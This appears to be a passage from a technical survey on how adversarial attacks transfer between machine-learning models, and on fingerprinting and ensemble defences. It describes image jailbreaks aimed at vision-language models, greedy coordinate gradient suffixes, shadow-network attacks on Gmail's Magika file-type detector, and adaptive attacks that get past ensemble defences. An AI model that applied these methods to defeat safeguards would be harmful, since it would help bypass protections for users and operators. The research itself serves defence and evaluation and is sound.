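| Original digit recogniser | 42% |
| Trained on images of digits instead of sound | 19% |
| Hand-designed sound features removed | 60% |
| Recurrent layer replaced by a convolutional one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

The original system labels many short slices of a recording and combines the labels into a word. When it had to give only one label for the whole recording, as an image classifier does, almost every attack transferred. Longer outputs made attacks transfer less often. Attacks also transferred less often when the researchers fed images through the same system, so sound itself isn't the obstacle.

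The 99% figure isn't directly comparable with the rates for images. The attack penalised large changes but didn't cap them, and the researchers kept only examples that the attacked copy classified with more than 99% confidence. The five copies also shared a seed, so they may have been more alike than ordinary seed replicas. When the researchers made similar changes to DeepSpeech, the transfer rate stayed at 0%, which they attributed to the size of the model and its training data.

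### Shared pretraining makes speech attacks transfer

Many newer speech systems start from a model trained on recordings without transcripts. Developers then fine-tune it (train it further) on transcribed speech. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tested whether attacks transfer between systems that share this starting point.

They measured the word error rate, which is the number of inserted, missing and wrong words divided by the number of words in the reference sentence. It can exceed 100% if the system adds many words. In untargeted attacks, the reference is the correct transcript, so a high rate means the attack worked. Targeted attacks are instead scored against the attacker's chosen sentence, and a low rate indicates success.

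| Attacked system → tested system | Error on unaltered speech | Error after untargeted attack | Distance from attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer → recurrent network | 5.0% | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| Recurrent network → transformer | 4.1% | 34.3% | 108% |
| Two recurrent systems with the same encoder | 5.0% | 121% | 85.8% |
| Wav2Vec2, 960 hours → 100 hours | 6.3% | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Wav2Vec2, 100 hours → 960 hours | 3.5% | 84.4% | 61.1% |

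The two Wav2Vec2 systems started from the same pretrained model, and the hours refer to the transcribed speech used for fine-tuning. Even targeted attacks partly transferred between them. Among the other systems, targeted attacks almost entirely failed to transfer, but untargeted ones still caused some transcription errors. DeepSpeech replicas might therefore share weaknesses that the 2020 test missed because it counted only exact phrases.

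Attacks can also transfer between models that don't share inherited weights. An attack on a larger Wav2Vec2 model brought the smaller one's output to within 62.7% of the attacker's sentence, although the two had different architectures and initial weights. An attack on the smaller model brought the larger one's output only to within 91.4%, so this transfer was mostly one-way.

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) found the same risk in four large speech models and three languages. Untargeted attacks on the public versions raised the average word error rate of privately fine-tuned versions from 16.4% to 92.6%. The attacks still transferred to some extent after 1,000 hours of fine-tuning. A private system can thus inherit weaknesses from the public model it was fine-tuned from, much as the compressed and stolen copies of image classifiers did.

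### Images shown to language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and replies in text. In most of the models tested here, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a smaller network called the connector converts these into a form the language model can use.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested images designed to make vision-language models comply with harmful requests. Across more than 40 models, the images always worked on the models they were made for but hardly ever on others. It made no difference whether the models shared an image encoder or a language model.

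The attack partially transferred in only two situations. In the first, the models started with identical weights, including those of the randomly initialised connector, and had overlapping training data. The harmfulness score of the target model's replies rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. In the second, the target was a later version of the attacked model, saved after more training. Transfer weakened as training continued. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% or so without an attack.

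The first comparison is nearly the reverse of a seed test, because it keeps the initial weights fixed and changes the data. A third comparison is closer to a seed test. It used two models that started with identical weights, but one had an extra training stage that adjusted only the connector. Attacks didn't transfer between them. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage is like giving the connector different initial weights for the main stage. This hints that the connector's seed may matter a lot, but the amount of training also differed.

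Gupta and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that study, attribute this to the connector. They argue that each connector arranges image information in its own way, so an altered image affects the language model like the internal perturbations that rarely transferred between their image classifiers.

One study tested attacks on 13 versions of one Llama model, saved at different points during fine-tuning on different datasets. The versions' internal representations were very similar, with an average cosine above 0.9, and attacks on their internal inputs transferred well. Between independently developed language models, the average cosine was below 0.05 and these attacks mostly failed to transfer. Text attacks on vision-language models could transfer, but success on models not used to create the attack ranged from 0% to 100%.

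The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Different internal arrangements alone can't stop an altered image from transferring, so the models must also differ in how their outputs respond to small changes in an image. The connector may cause that difference, but confirming it would require an experiment with connectors that differ only in their random seed.

Some image attacks do transfer between systems of this kind. *X-Transfer Attacks* describes perturbations that work across many models based on CLIP, a widely used image encoder trained on pictures and their captions. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports that altered images succeeded 82% of the time with one CLIP encoder and 39% to 52% with three other encoders, though it treats these figures as only indicative. The failures Schaeffer and colleagues found therefore don't apply to every kind of image attack.

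### The missing test on language models

*PolyPythias* (2025) already provides a suitable set of seed replicas. It added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. The seeds also change the order of the training data, so differences between runs don't come from the initial weights alone. *PolyPythias* compared the models' performance on ordinary tasks, their internal representations and how their weights developed during training. It found that training was stable, with some exceptions.

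No published study seems to have tested whether adversarial examples transfer between speech or language models trained with different seeds. In the closest text result, from *Antares-Smaug* (2026), attacks succeeded on average 31.2% of the time against one fine-tuned model and 29.5% against another that apparently differed only in its seed. These averages are similar, but they don't show whether the same inputs fooled both models.

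With ten seeds per size, an experimenter could attack one model, protect five and keep four for testing. They would first collect questions that all ten answer correctly, probably from an easier exam than MMLU because the models are small. They would then reword questions to fool the attacked model, without protecting any others, and measure how often those rewordings also fool the other nine. Next, they would look for selective rewordings, which fool the attacked model but not the five protected ones. Testing these on the remaining four would show whether protection extends to new seeds, as it did for Nakkiran's images.

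## Can an input be usable by one chosen network and useless to the rest?

The owner of the data can make such an input if they have the chosen network's first-layer weights and accept that people won't be able to read the input either. In *Catch-Only-One*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) add heavy noise to an image along directions that the authorised network's first layer almost ignores. That network classifies the image nearly as well as before, while the other networks they tested mostly do no better than guessing. A hospital could in principle use this method to send scans to one diagnostic service in a form that other models can't use. Selective attacks with small perturbations also leave one network working while others fail, but this method allows noise as large as the owner likes.

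### Noise that the first layer ignores

The first step in most networks is to multiply the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

$$W = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions $v_i$ in the input space. The diagonal entries of $S$ are the singular values $s_i$, and moving the input one unit along $v_i$ changes the layer's output by a distance of $s_i$. Wang and colleagues select the directions whose singular values are at most a threshold $\tau$, which they set to $10^{-4}$. They draw a random number $z_i$ for each one and add

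$$\delta = \sum_{i:\, s_i \le \tau} z_i v_i$$

They then scale $\delta$ to the strength they want. The method needs no training, and the directions don't depend on the image.

Suppose the authorised network's first layer is the 1-by-2 matrix $W = (3 \;\; 4)$. It responds to the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ with a singular value of 5 and ignores the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose singular value is 0. The input $(1, 1)$ gives an output of 7. Adding 10 units of noise along the ignored direction turns the input into $(9, -5)$, and the output is still $27 - 20 = 7$. Other first layers may or may not notice the change:

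| First layer | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (9, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| (3 4), authorised | 7 | 7 |
| (4 3) | 7 | 21 |
| (6 8) | 14 | 14 |

The second layer's weights have a correlation of 0.96 with the authorised layer's, but the noise is large enough to triple the second layer's output. The noise has no effect on the third layer, however large it is, because it lies in a direction that both the third layer and the authorised layer are insensitive to.

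Real first layers are more complicated. ResNet-50's first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 7 × 7 pixels with three colour values each. A patch has 147 values and produces 64 outputs, so changes along at least 83 independent directions don't affect those outputs. However, the patches overlap, and a change that doesn't affect one patch's outputs may affect the next patch's. Across the whole image, the layer has 802,816 outputs for 150,528 inputs, so the counts alone don't guarantee that any change leaves all the outputs the same.

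### How much must each network change?

The first bound limits the effect on the authorised network. If there are $k$ ignored directions and each $z_i$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then for any $t > 0$

$$\|W(x+\delta) - Wx\|_2 < \tau\sqrt{k\sigma^2 + t}$$

This limit fails with probability at most $2k\sigma^4/t^2$. With $k = 100$ ignored directions, $\sigma = 1$, $t = 100$ and $\tau = 10^{-4}$, the first layer's output moves by less than 0.0014 at least 98% of the time, even though the noise typically has length 10.

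The second bound says how much another network's first layer, $W'$, must change. It can't hold for every network, since one with the same ignored directions wouldn't change at all. It therefore needs a misalignment condition. Let the columns of $V_{\text{ign}}$ be the directions that $W$ ignores and those of $V'_{\text{resp}}$ the directions to which $W'$ responds. The condition is

$$\|V_{\text{resp}}'^\top V_{\text{ign}}\|_2 \ge \alpha > 0$$

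In words, at least one direction ignored by the authorised network must have a cosine of $\alpha$ or more with a direction to which the other network responds. For the layer (4 3) in the example, $\alpha$ is 0.28. If $s'_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value among the directions to which $W'$ responds, then

$$\|W'\delta\|_2 - \|W\delta\|_2 \ge c\,\alpha\, s'_{\min}\,\sigma - \tau\sqrt{k\sigma^2+t}$$

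with probability at least $1 - c\sqrt{2/\pi} - 2k\sigma^4/t^2$. The constant $c$ trades the size of the guaranteed change against its probability. At $c = 0.1$, its term costs about 8 percentage points.

An earlier version of the paper gave only an upper limit on a difference between the two first layers, which can't show that the second one must change. The November 2026 revision corrects this by adding this lower limit.

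Both bounds cover only the first layer. To extend them to the networks' final outputs, Wang and colleagues assume that the authorised network's later layers amplify differences by no more than a known factor, and that the other network's later layers shrink differences by no more than a known factor. The second assumption is doubtful, because classifiers have to discard many differences to give two photographs of dogs the same label. A large change in the output also doesn't guarantee a wrong label. The evidence that other networks fail therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

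### Results and noise levels

Wang and colleagues measure noise by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. If $r$ is the root-mean-square change to a pixel value, as a fraction of the full range, then

$$\text{PSNR} = -20 \log_{10} r$$

A PSNR of 20 dB means a typical change of a tenth of the full range, and 0 dB means a change as large as the range itself. Both are large compared with the usual adversarial limit of 8/255, which corresponds to about 30 dB if every value changes by the maximum allowed.

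Even this conversion is only nominal, because the paper computes PSNR with a peak value of 255 on inputs already rescaled for the network. Rescaled pixel values usually lie between about −2 and 3, so an error of a tenth of 255 would hide the picture. That would fit the paper's description of the encoded images as visually unstructured.

The earlier version reports these ImageNet accuracies at 20 dB, where guessing would score 0.1%:

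| Authorised network | Its accuracy on clean images | Its accuracy on encoded images | Accuracy of the four other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 80.2% | 0.0–0.1% |
| ViT-B | 81.6% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| SwinV2-T | 80.9% | 71.7% | 4.3–12.9% |
| DeiT-B | 79.9% | 79.3% | 0.0–1.0% |
| MambaVision-T | 82.4% | 81.0% | 0.0–5.8% |

SwinV2-T is the weak case, since it lost 9 points itself and left the other networks with some usable information. ResNet-50 lost only 0.1 points, even at 0 dB. On CIFAR-10, the authorised networks scored between 88.4% and 98.7%, and the others scored between 5.5% and 20.6%. Guessing would give 10%.

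The method also worked on a vision-language model. InternVL3-1B scored 72.6% on encoded images from a multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 72.7% on the originals. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores on the same encoded images stayed low.

Encoding an image takes about 0.11 milliseconds. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a network compute on encrypted data, took Wang and colleagues more than 30 minutes per image, but it gives a much stronger kind of protection.

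### Would any strong noise do the same?

The noise is strong enough that it could defeat the unauthorised networks whatever its direction. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, which is to add random noise of the same strength and measure every network's accuracy.

Its closest control measures picture quality. Wang and colleagues trained a network to restore noisy images. It raised the quality of images with ordinary Gaussian noise from 15.8 dB to between 33.5 and 35.9 dB, but that of encoded images only from 10.2 dB to between 10.5 and 10.9 dB. This suggests that encoded images are harder to restore. But they started with nearly twice as much noise, and the comparison doesn't show how well an unauthorised classifier would do on either kind of image.

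If plain noise were just as damaging, the method would still do what the data owner wants, because the authorised network keeps working. But the other networks' failure would then be weak evidence that they differ from the authorised one in any interesting way.

### Different weights, but not different seeds

Wang and colleagues also tested networks with the same architecture as the authorised network but different weights. These scored between 8.2% and 21.0% on CIFAR-10 and between 0.0% and 1.2% on ImageNet, so sharing an architecture barely helped them use the inputs.

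However, these networks have different weights because they were trained on different datasets, so they aren't seed replicas. Wang and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 networks by fine-tuning ImageNet networks for ten passes through the data, so some of the pairs may be a network and its fine-tuned version. That would make the failure more striking, but large noise does magnify small differences in weights. In the example, changing the authorised layer from (3 4) to (3.1 4) moves the clean output only from 7 to 7.1, but the encoded output from 7 to 7.9. An owner might therefore have to re-encode the data whenever the authorised network is updated.

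It's unclear whether the method would work on true replicas. Natural images vary very little in some directions, so fitting them barely changes the weights there. If those weights keep their random starting values, replicas will respond differently to noise in those directions and the method should work. But if weight decay shrinks the weights towards zero, none of the replicas will respond to that noise, and all of them will be able to read the image.

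The earlier version of the paper argued that networks trained on the same data can have different singular directions, because several singular values are often nearly equal and the data then don't determine the exact directions. This argument is not enough, because if the directions only rotate among those that a network ignores, the ignored subspace stays the same, and so does the network's immunity to the noise.

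### Removing the noise

Someone who knows the ignored directions can remove everything in the image that lies along them. In the example, this turns $(9, -5)$ into $(0.84, 1.12)$, and the unauthorised layer (4 3) then gives 6.72, close to the 7 it gave for the original input. The removal loses only the small part of the original input that lay along the ignored direction.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can partly undo the encoding and that it requires only an estimate of the directions, not access to the network. They assume that outsiders can't get a good estimate without the first-layer weights or a huge number of queries. But if the owner releases many images with noise in the same directions, outsiders may be able to estimate those directions from the images, which will vary far more along them than ordinary photographs do. An opponent who controls training could also make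 a new network more sensitive to the affected directions.

Authorising several networks is harder. The owner can encode a separate copy for each, or add noise only along directions that all of them ignore. Those directions quickly run out as more networks are authorised. For example, if (3 4) and (4 3) were both authorised, none would be left.

### Recognising a model by its answer

An input that only one model answers in a particular way can also reveal which model a website or app uses. Researchers call such an input a fingerprint. Unlike a watermark, which the owner builds in during training, a fingerprint can be derived from a model that is already trained.

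For image classifiers, the fingerprint is usually an adversarial example. *IrisFP* (2026) explains that fine-tuning or pruning a stolen network shifts its decision boundaries, which can disable a fingerprint near a boundary. Earlier methods therefore pushed fingerprints deep into the wrong class. But such examples also transfer to unrelated networks more often, and *IrisFP* found that existing methods were weak on either uniqueness or robustness. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) adds that these methods chose the distance from the boundary by trial and error, which can make their verdicts inconsistent.

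Lukas and colleagues designed fingerprints to work on copies of a network but not on independent networks. For copies retrained on CIFAR-10, the fingerprints achieved an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 1.0, meaning that every copy tested matched the fingerprint better than every independent network did. A thief could still remove the fingerprint by training the copy from scratch with adversarial training.

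### A number that only one language model gives

In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to language models. They ask a model for a random string of digits and add a suffix of apparently meaningless text to the request. They find the suffix with greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm originally used to make models comply with harmful requests. Over 1,500 steps, the algorithm swaps pieces of the suffix to make one model more likely to answer with a number chosen in advance, such as 314. Other models should still answer more or less at random.

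Simpler ways of identifying a model failed. Several models misidentified themselves when asked, and an app's operator can instruct a model to give a false identity. Asking for four random digits without a suffix didn't distinguish Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B, which all answered "1234" every time.

Each cell below gives the rate at which the right model produced the chosen number, followed by the rate for wrong models:

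| Model | Three digits | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 99.3% / 0.83% | 95.2% / 0.20% | 76.8% / 0.001% |
| Guanaco-7B | 100% / 0.81% | 100% / 0.01% | 96.0% / 0.001% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96.0% / 0.10% | 97.0% / 0.01% | 75.5% / 0.001% |

Longer numbers make accidental matches rarer but are harder to produce, as with longer target phrases in speech recognition. The smallest error rates are partly theoretical, because Gubri and colleagues report either the observed rate or the rate for random guessing, whichever is larger. They collected ten answers to each of 100 suffixes from each of nine other models, and those 9,000 answers are too few to confirm an error rate of one in 100,000.

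Avoiding shared patterns mattered here too. One suffix contained the fragments "forty seven", "ones" and "XIII", and Guanaco-13B consistently answered 4713, the number intended for Llama-2-7B. Any model that can read number words might give the same answer. Gubri and colleagues therefore banned digits and 445 words associated with numbers, which cut false matches for Llama-2 from 3.82% to 0.13%. They also suggest penalising suffixes that work on other models, much as Nakkiran's loss did for images.

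Suffixes that made the 7B version of Llama-2, Guanaco or Vicuna give the chosen number never made the 13B version of the same model do so. The two versions share training data but differ in size, so this doesn't test networks that differ only in their random seed. The suffixes also failed under some system prompts, the instructions that an app's operator gives the model, and a filter that rejects improbable text could block them.

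Even a low error rate can mislead an owner who tests many apps. Suppose the owner sends one four-digit Llama-2 suffix to 10,000 apps, 20 of which use the model. At the rates in the table, about 19 of those 20 would match, but so would about 20 apps that don't use it. A second suffix would remove most of the false matches if the errors were independent, but they might not be, because both suffixes might work on the same model if it is similar to Llama-2.

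Newer fingerprints are also meant to recognise modified versions of a model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) also optimises suffixes, but adds a term for robustness to the loss. When it used a loss designed for image classifiers instead, which lacks this term, the fingerprints missed most of the models they should have recognised. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tests fingerprints on a benchmark of 149 model instances and separately reports performance when at most 5% of unrelated models match. That limit is reasonable for comparing methods, but it allows far too many false matches to support an accusation.

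Ordinary questions can be much less reliable. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers to eight fixed questions. LLMmap ranked the correct parent model first for 5 of 22 suspects and among the top three for 11. Its AUC was about 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. This task is harder than recognising an unmodified model, so the result isn't directly comparable with those for *TRAP*.

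### False accusations

Shared weaknesses let a dishonest accuser make an independent network look stolen. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an accuser who secretly makes adversarial examples that transfer widely and registers them as the fingerprint of their own network. The accuser needs only similar training data, not access to the victim's network, so the registration's timestamp can predate that network. When the victim later releases their independent network, it gives the registered wrong answers and appears to be a copy.

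A judge has to decide how many matching answers count as proof of copying. Liu and colleagues consider three thresholds: the highest match among independent networks, the lowest match among known copies, and the average over both groups. The first makes false claims easy, and the second lets thieves escape more easily. Liu and colleagues regard the third as the most sensible.

An accuser could beat the third, as the fingerprints of Lukas and colleagues show. With their smaller limit on perturbation size, the threshold would be about 64%, halfway between the match rates for copies and for independent networks. With their larger limit, independent networks matched 75% of the time. An accuser who used the larger perturbations without the judge noticing could therefore win a claim against a typical independent network.

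Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes and tested several well-known ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and on Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition. Their false ownership claims succeeded against every scheme they tested in realistic configurations. They argue that preventing such claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples.

One response is to require a specific answer that an unrelated model is unlikely to give. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), *FIT-Print* (2025) does this by optimising fingerprints towards a signature specific to one model. The random numbers in *TRAP* offer similar protection against accidental matches, but less against fraud. Gubri and colleagues created suffixes that made both Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B give the chosen number more than 80% of the time, and a dishonest owner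 could deliberately do the same. A judge would need to test the suffix on models known to be independent, including close relatives of the suspect, before treating a match as evidence of theft.

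## Does a new random seed or a group of networks protect against attack?

A new random seed gives some protection against an attacker who trains a single shadow network, but much less against one who trains several. A group of networks can resist examples made for any one member, but an attacker who knows all the members can often find one perturbation that fools the whole group.

### Retraining a network already in use

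The clearest practical test comes from Gmail, which uses a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file so that the right malware scanner checks it. Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail at first ran the same weights, so anyone could compute the gradients of the network in use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr and colleagues tested whether retraining the network privately with a new seed would solve this.

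The experiment used 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised. The success rates mentioned earlier, about 90% on the attacked network and 35% on a retrained one, are for changes of 10 bytes. The networks differed in their initial weights and in the order of the training data. The attacker's data may also have come from a similar collection rather than the same one, so the networks may have differed in more than their random seeds.

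The protection shrank when the attacker trained more shadow networks and looked for changes that fooled them all. Even one extra network helped noticeably, and with many the success rate approached that of a direct attack. The linear model shows why. Let the target and $m$ shadow networks all have a margin of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another. If the attacker pushes against the sum of the shadow networks' weights, the target fails at length

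$$\frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

| Correlation | One shadow network | Two | Ten | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 7.14 | 5.39 | 3.40 | 2.67 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.48 | 1.41 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.12 |

A direct attack needs a push of length 1. As in the earlier examples, averaging across networks cancels their individual differences, so the attacker doesn't need to guess the target's seed. The numbers don't carry over to Magika, because byte changes are discrete rather than small and continuous, but the same reasoning should apply.

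Nasr and colleagues found similar problems with other ways of making the private network different: changing its architecture, secretly changing which parts of a file it reads, and fine-tuning the public copy so that its gradients pointed away from the private one's. Each made a single shadow network less useful to the attacker, but training more of them raised the attacker's success again. When the reading positions were secret, enough shadow networks raised the success rate above 90%. Adversarial training had a different drawback, lowering accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it allowed 10 changed bytes and to below 90% when it allowed 15.

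Google adopted a defence that uses one round of AES encryption with a secret key to scramble the file's bytes before the network reads them. An attacker who trained 512 networks with other keys and seeds had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Networks trained with different keys probably have much less in common than networks trained with different seeds, so averaging them reveals less about the target. The key doesn't protect against an attacker who obtains it along with the weights, or who can send the system a very large number of queries.

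### Choosing a network at random

A defender can also keep several networks and pick one at random for each query. Zhou and colleagues designed their 2018 pools for this purpose. Besides the random draw described earlier, they tried a majority vote of all ten networks, again giving the attacker full access to only one. These are the accuracies under targeted PGD:

| Dataset and $L_\infty$ limit | Attacked network | Random draw | Majority vote |
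|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 43.5% | 71.7% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.08 | 15.8% | 58.1% | 66.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 55.8% | 80.0% | 93.6% |
| Traffic signs, 0.06 | 46.5% | 64.7% | 74.9% |

The vote did better than the random draw because the draw sometimes picked the attacked network, whereas that network cast only one of the ten votes. At 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the vote was as accurate as a single network on unaltered images.

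In these tests, however, the attacker targets one network and ignores the other nine. The tests measure whether the attack transfers, but they don't show what happens when someone attacks the whole pool.

Choosing a network at random for each query would give only limited protection, even if the networks shared no weaknesses. Suppose an attacker can always fool any one of $M$ networks, but no perturbation fools two. Each attack then succeeds with probability $1/M$. With ten networks, an attacker who submits the same perturbed image seven times has a 52% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A majority vote would withstand this attack as long as no perturbation fools several networks at once.

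### Training networks to have different gradients

Instead of relying on chance differences between seeds, a defender can train the networks to be different. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, add a penalty for each pair of networks A and B in a group:

$$\lambda_a \left| \cos\left(\nabla_x J_A, \nabla_x J_B\right) \right| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le r} \left( \|\nabla_{\hat{x}} J_A\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat{x}} J_B\|_2 \right)$$

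The first term is smallest when the two gradients are perpendicular. Without the absolute value, training would favour exactly opposite gradients, which Yang and colleagues regard as contradictory rather than diverse. The second term searches within $r$ of the image for the point where the gradients are largest, and penalises their size there. This is meant to make the networks smooth, so that their gradients change slowly from point to point. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy plus the sum of both terms, averaged over all pairs of networks.

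Perpendicular gradients at an image aren't enough, because two jagged decision boundaries can still run close together nearby. Yang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability that a targeted example transfers:

$$\frac{\xi_A + \xi_B}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon g\left(1 + \sqrt{(1+S)/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the networks' average losses on unaltered images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss of either network for the target label on those images. $S$ is the highest cosine between their gradients, $g$ is the largest gradient size, and $\beta$ is the fastest rate at which a gradient can change with distance. The limit applies only when the denominator is positive. Changing the gradients from identical ($S = 1$) to perpendicular ($S = 0$) reduces the middle term only from $2\epsilon g$ to about $1.71\epsilon g$, and $\beta$ can be very large for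 rough networks.

The experiments agree. This table shows the accuracy of whole groups under 50 steps of PGD, computed with full knowledge of every member:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular gradients only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Also small gradients at the training images | 15.7% | 0.5% | 73.4% | 30.2% |
| Full TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% | 93.0% | 85.1% |
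| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 28.8% |

DVERGE, an earlier method, trains the members of a group to rely on different non-robust features. The group with perpendicular gradients alone kept 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against single-step FGSM at 0.02, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero at 0.01. Such a gap is typical of networks whose gradients poorly predict the loss a short distance away.

Yang and colleagues also measured transfer between members, using PGD with limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.04 on CIFAR-10. Only TRS and DVERGE groups had low transfer. Groups trained with GAL, an older method that also pushes gradients apart but doesn't smooth the networks, had much more.

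It is hard to say how much of TRS's robustness comes from diversity. Its smoothness term penalises large gradients, which makes each network harder to fool on its own, and Yang and colleagues found that this term contributed slightly more than the diversity term. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that smoothing the networks by limiting how fast their outputs can change made each one more robust but raised the transfer rate between them. The two findings are compatible, because two smooth networks can still have nearly identical gradients unless training makes those gradients differ.

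### Which networks to combine

Ravikumar and colleagues took a simpler approach in *TREND*. They trained many kinds of network, measured transfer between every pair, and combined the pairs with the least transfer. Changing the seed had made little difference to the transfer rate, so they looked for other sources of diversity.

Input precision was the most useful difference between networks. Those that received images rounded to one or two bits per colour value were much harder to fool with examples made for other networks. Architecture also mattered, as examples made for VGG networks fooled ResNets more often than the reverse. ResNets were generally the easiest targets, so Ravikumar and colleagues advise defenders to avoid them.

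They also suggest mixing networks trained with SGD and Adam, because transfer between the two was lopsided. With a high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet-18, 88.3% of examples made for SGD networks fooled Adam networks, but only 14.9% of those made for Adam networks fooled SGD networks. This only weakly supports the advice, because the same confidence setting produced much larger perturbations for SGD networks. With PGD, which held both to the same perturbation limit, the rates were 91.6% from SGD to Adam and 95.3% the other way. The case for mixing optimisers is somewhat better for VGG11 with batch normalisation, where the PGD rates were 62.1% from SGD to Adam and 50.4% the other way.

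One of the best groups Ravikumar and colleagues tested combined three ResNet-18s, which received full-precision, one-bit and two-bit images and voted on the answer. When changes to the image were limited to 0.01, about a third of 8/255, the researchers rated the group 8.43 times as robust as the full-precision network but only 1.30 times as robust as the one-bit network. Most of the improvement therefore came from using lower-precision images, and combining the networks added a modest amount.

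### One perturbation against the whole group

The main objection to all these groups is that low transfer between members doesn't rule out a perturbation designed to fool every member. In the linear model, fooling $M$ networks with equal margins takes a perturbation of length

$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}}$$

Even if training makes every pair of gradients perpendicular ($\rho = 0$), fooling all $M$ networks takes a perturbation only $\sqrt{M}$ times as large as fooling one. For three networks, the factor is 1.73, or 1.41 if they decide by majority vote, because the attacker then needs to fool only two. Attacks on ordinary networks are usually allowed a much larger increase than this. In *TREND*, PGD perturbations at 8/255 were 7.9 times as large as the smallest ones that fooled a ResNet-18. By this rough calculation, a defender would need about 62 networks with perpendicular gradients before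 a joint attack reached the usual limit. Smoother networks help the defender mainly by increasing each network's own margin.

Finding the joint perturbation can still be difficult, which makes weak groups look strong. The usual method averages the members' gradients, but Ravikumar and colleagues found that one network with large gradients can dominate the average. If three members' gradients for a pixel are 10, −1 and −1, the average is positive even though two of the three would be easier to fool by darkening that pixel. Averaging only the signs gives each member equal weight. This made the attack up to 1.56 times as successful without extra computation, mostly for small perturbations.

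Choosing a network at random can also make a system look more robust than it is, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) explain with linear classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. Suppose two classifiers have perpendicular weights and margins of 1, and the attacker can use a perturbation of length 1.2. A perturbation along the average direction lowers each score by only 0.85, so it fools neither classifier, and the pair appears perfectly robust. A perturbation directly against one classifier would fool that classifier, which the system picks half the time.

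Their own attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, adjusting the perturbation's direction just enough to fool each one. It keeps each change only if the system's average accuracy doesn't rise. They tested ARC on pairs of networks trained by a method that Pinot and colleagues proposed in 2020. The first network in each pair is adversarially trained, and the second learns from the first one's adversarial examples. The system picks the first network about 90% of the time.

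| Networks, dataset and $L_\infty$ limit | First network alone, PGD | Random choice, averaged PGD | Random choice, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

An apparent gain of 12 to 15 percentage points became a loss of 3 to 5. Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often the system picked each of the two ResNet-20s and found that it was most robust to ARC when it always used the first.

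Their test of DVERGE shows most clearly how little protection low transfer guarantees. Three ResNet-20s trained with DVERGE kept about 87% accuracy on PGD examples made against one another, but each failed completely on examples made against itself. When one of the three was chosen at random for each prediction, with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 43.4% under averaged PGD and 14.9% under ARC. An image counts for at least a third if any network classifies it correctly, so under ARC at least one network was right on at most 45% of images. On the remaining 55% or more, a single perturbation fooled all three. Combining the outputs of three networks, instead of choosing one, didn't prevent attacks either. *DVERGE* (2020) reports 10.2% accuracy for such a group at a perturbation size of 0.02 and 2.2% at the next size tested, presumably 0.03.

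Earlier groups had failed in this way. Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained members to disagree about the wrong classes while agreeing on the right one. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed attacks for thirteen published defences, including this one, and got past them all. *DVERGE* also tested a group of eight networks trained by Pang's method. At 0.02, the group scored 4.9% when attacked with full knowledge but 0.4% on examples made for other networks. Full knowledge should never make an attacker weaker, so the direct attack was probably following misleading gradients.

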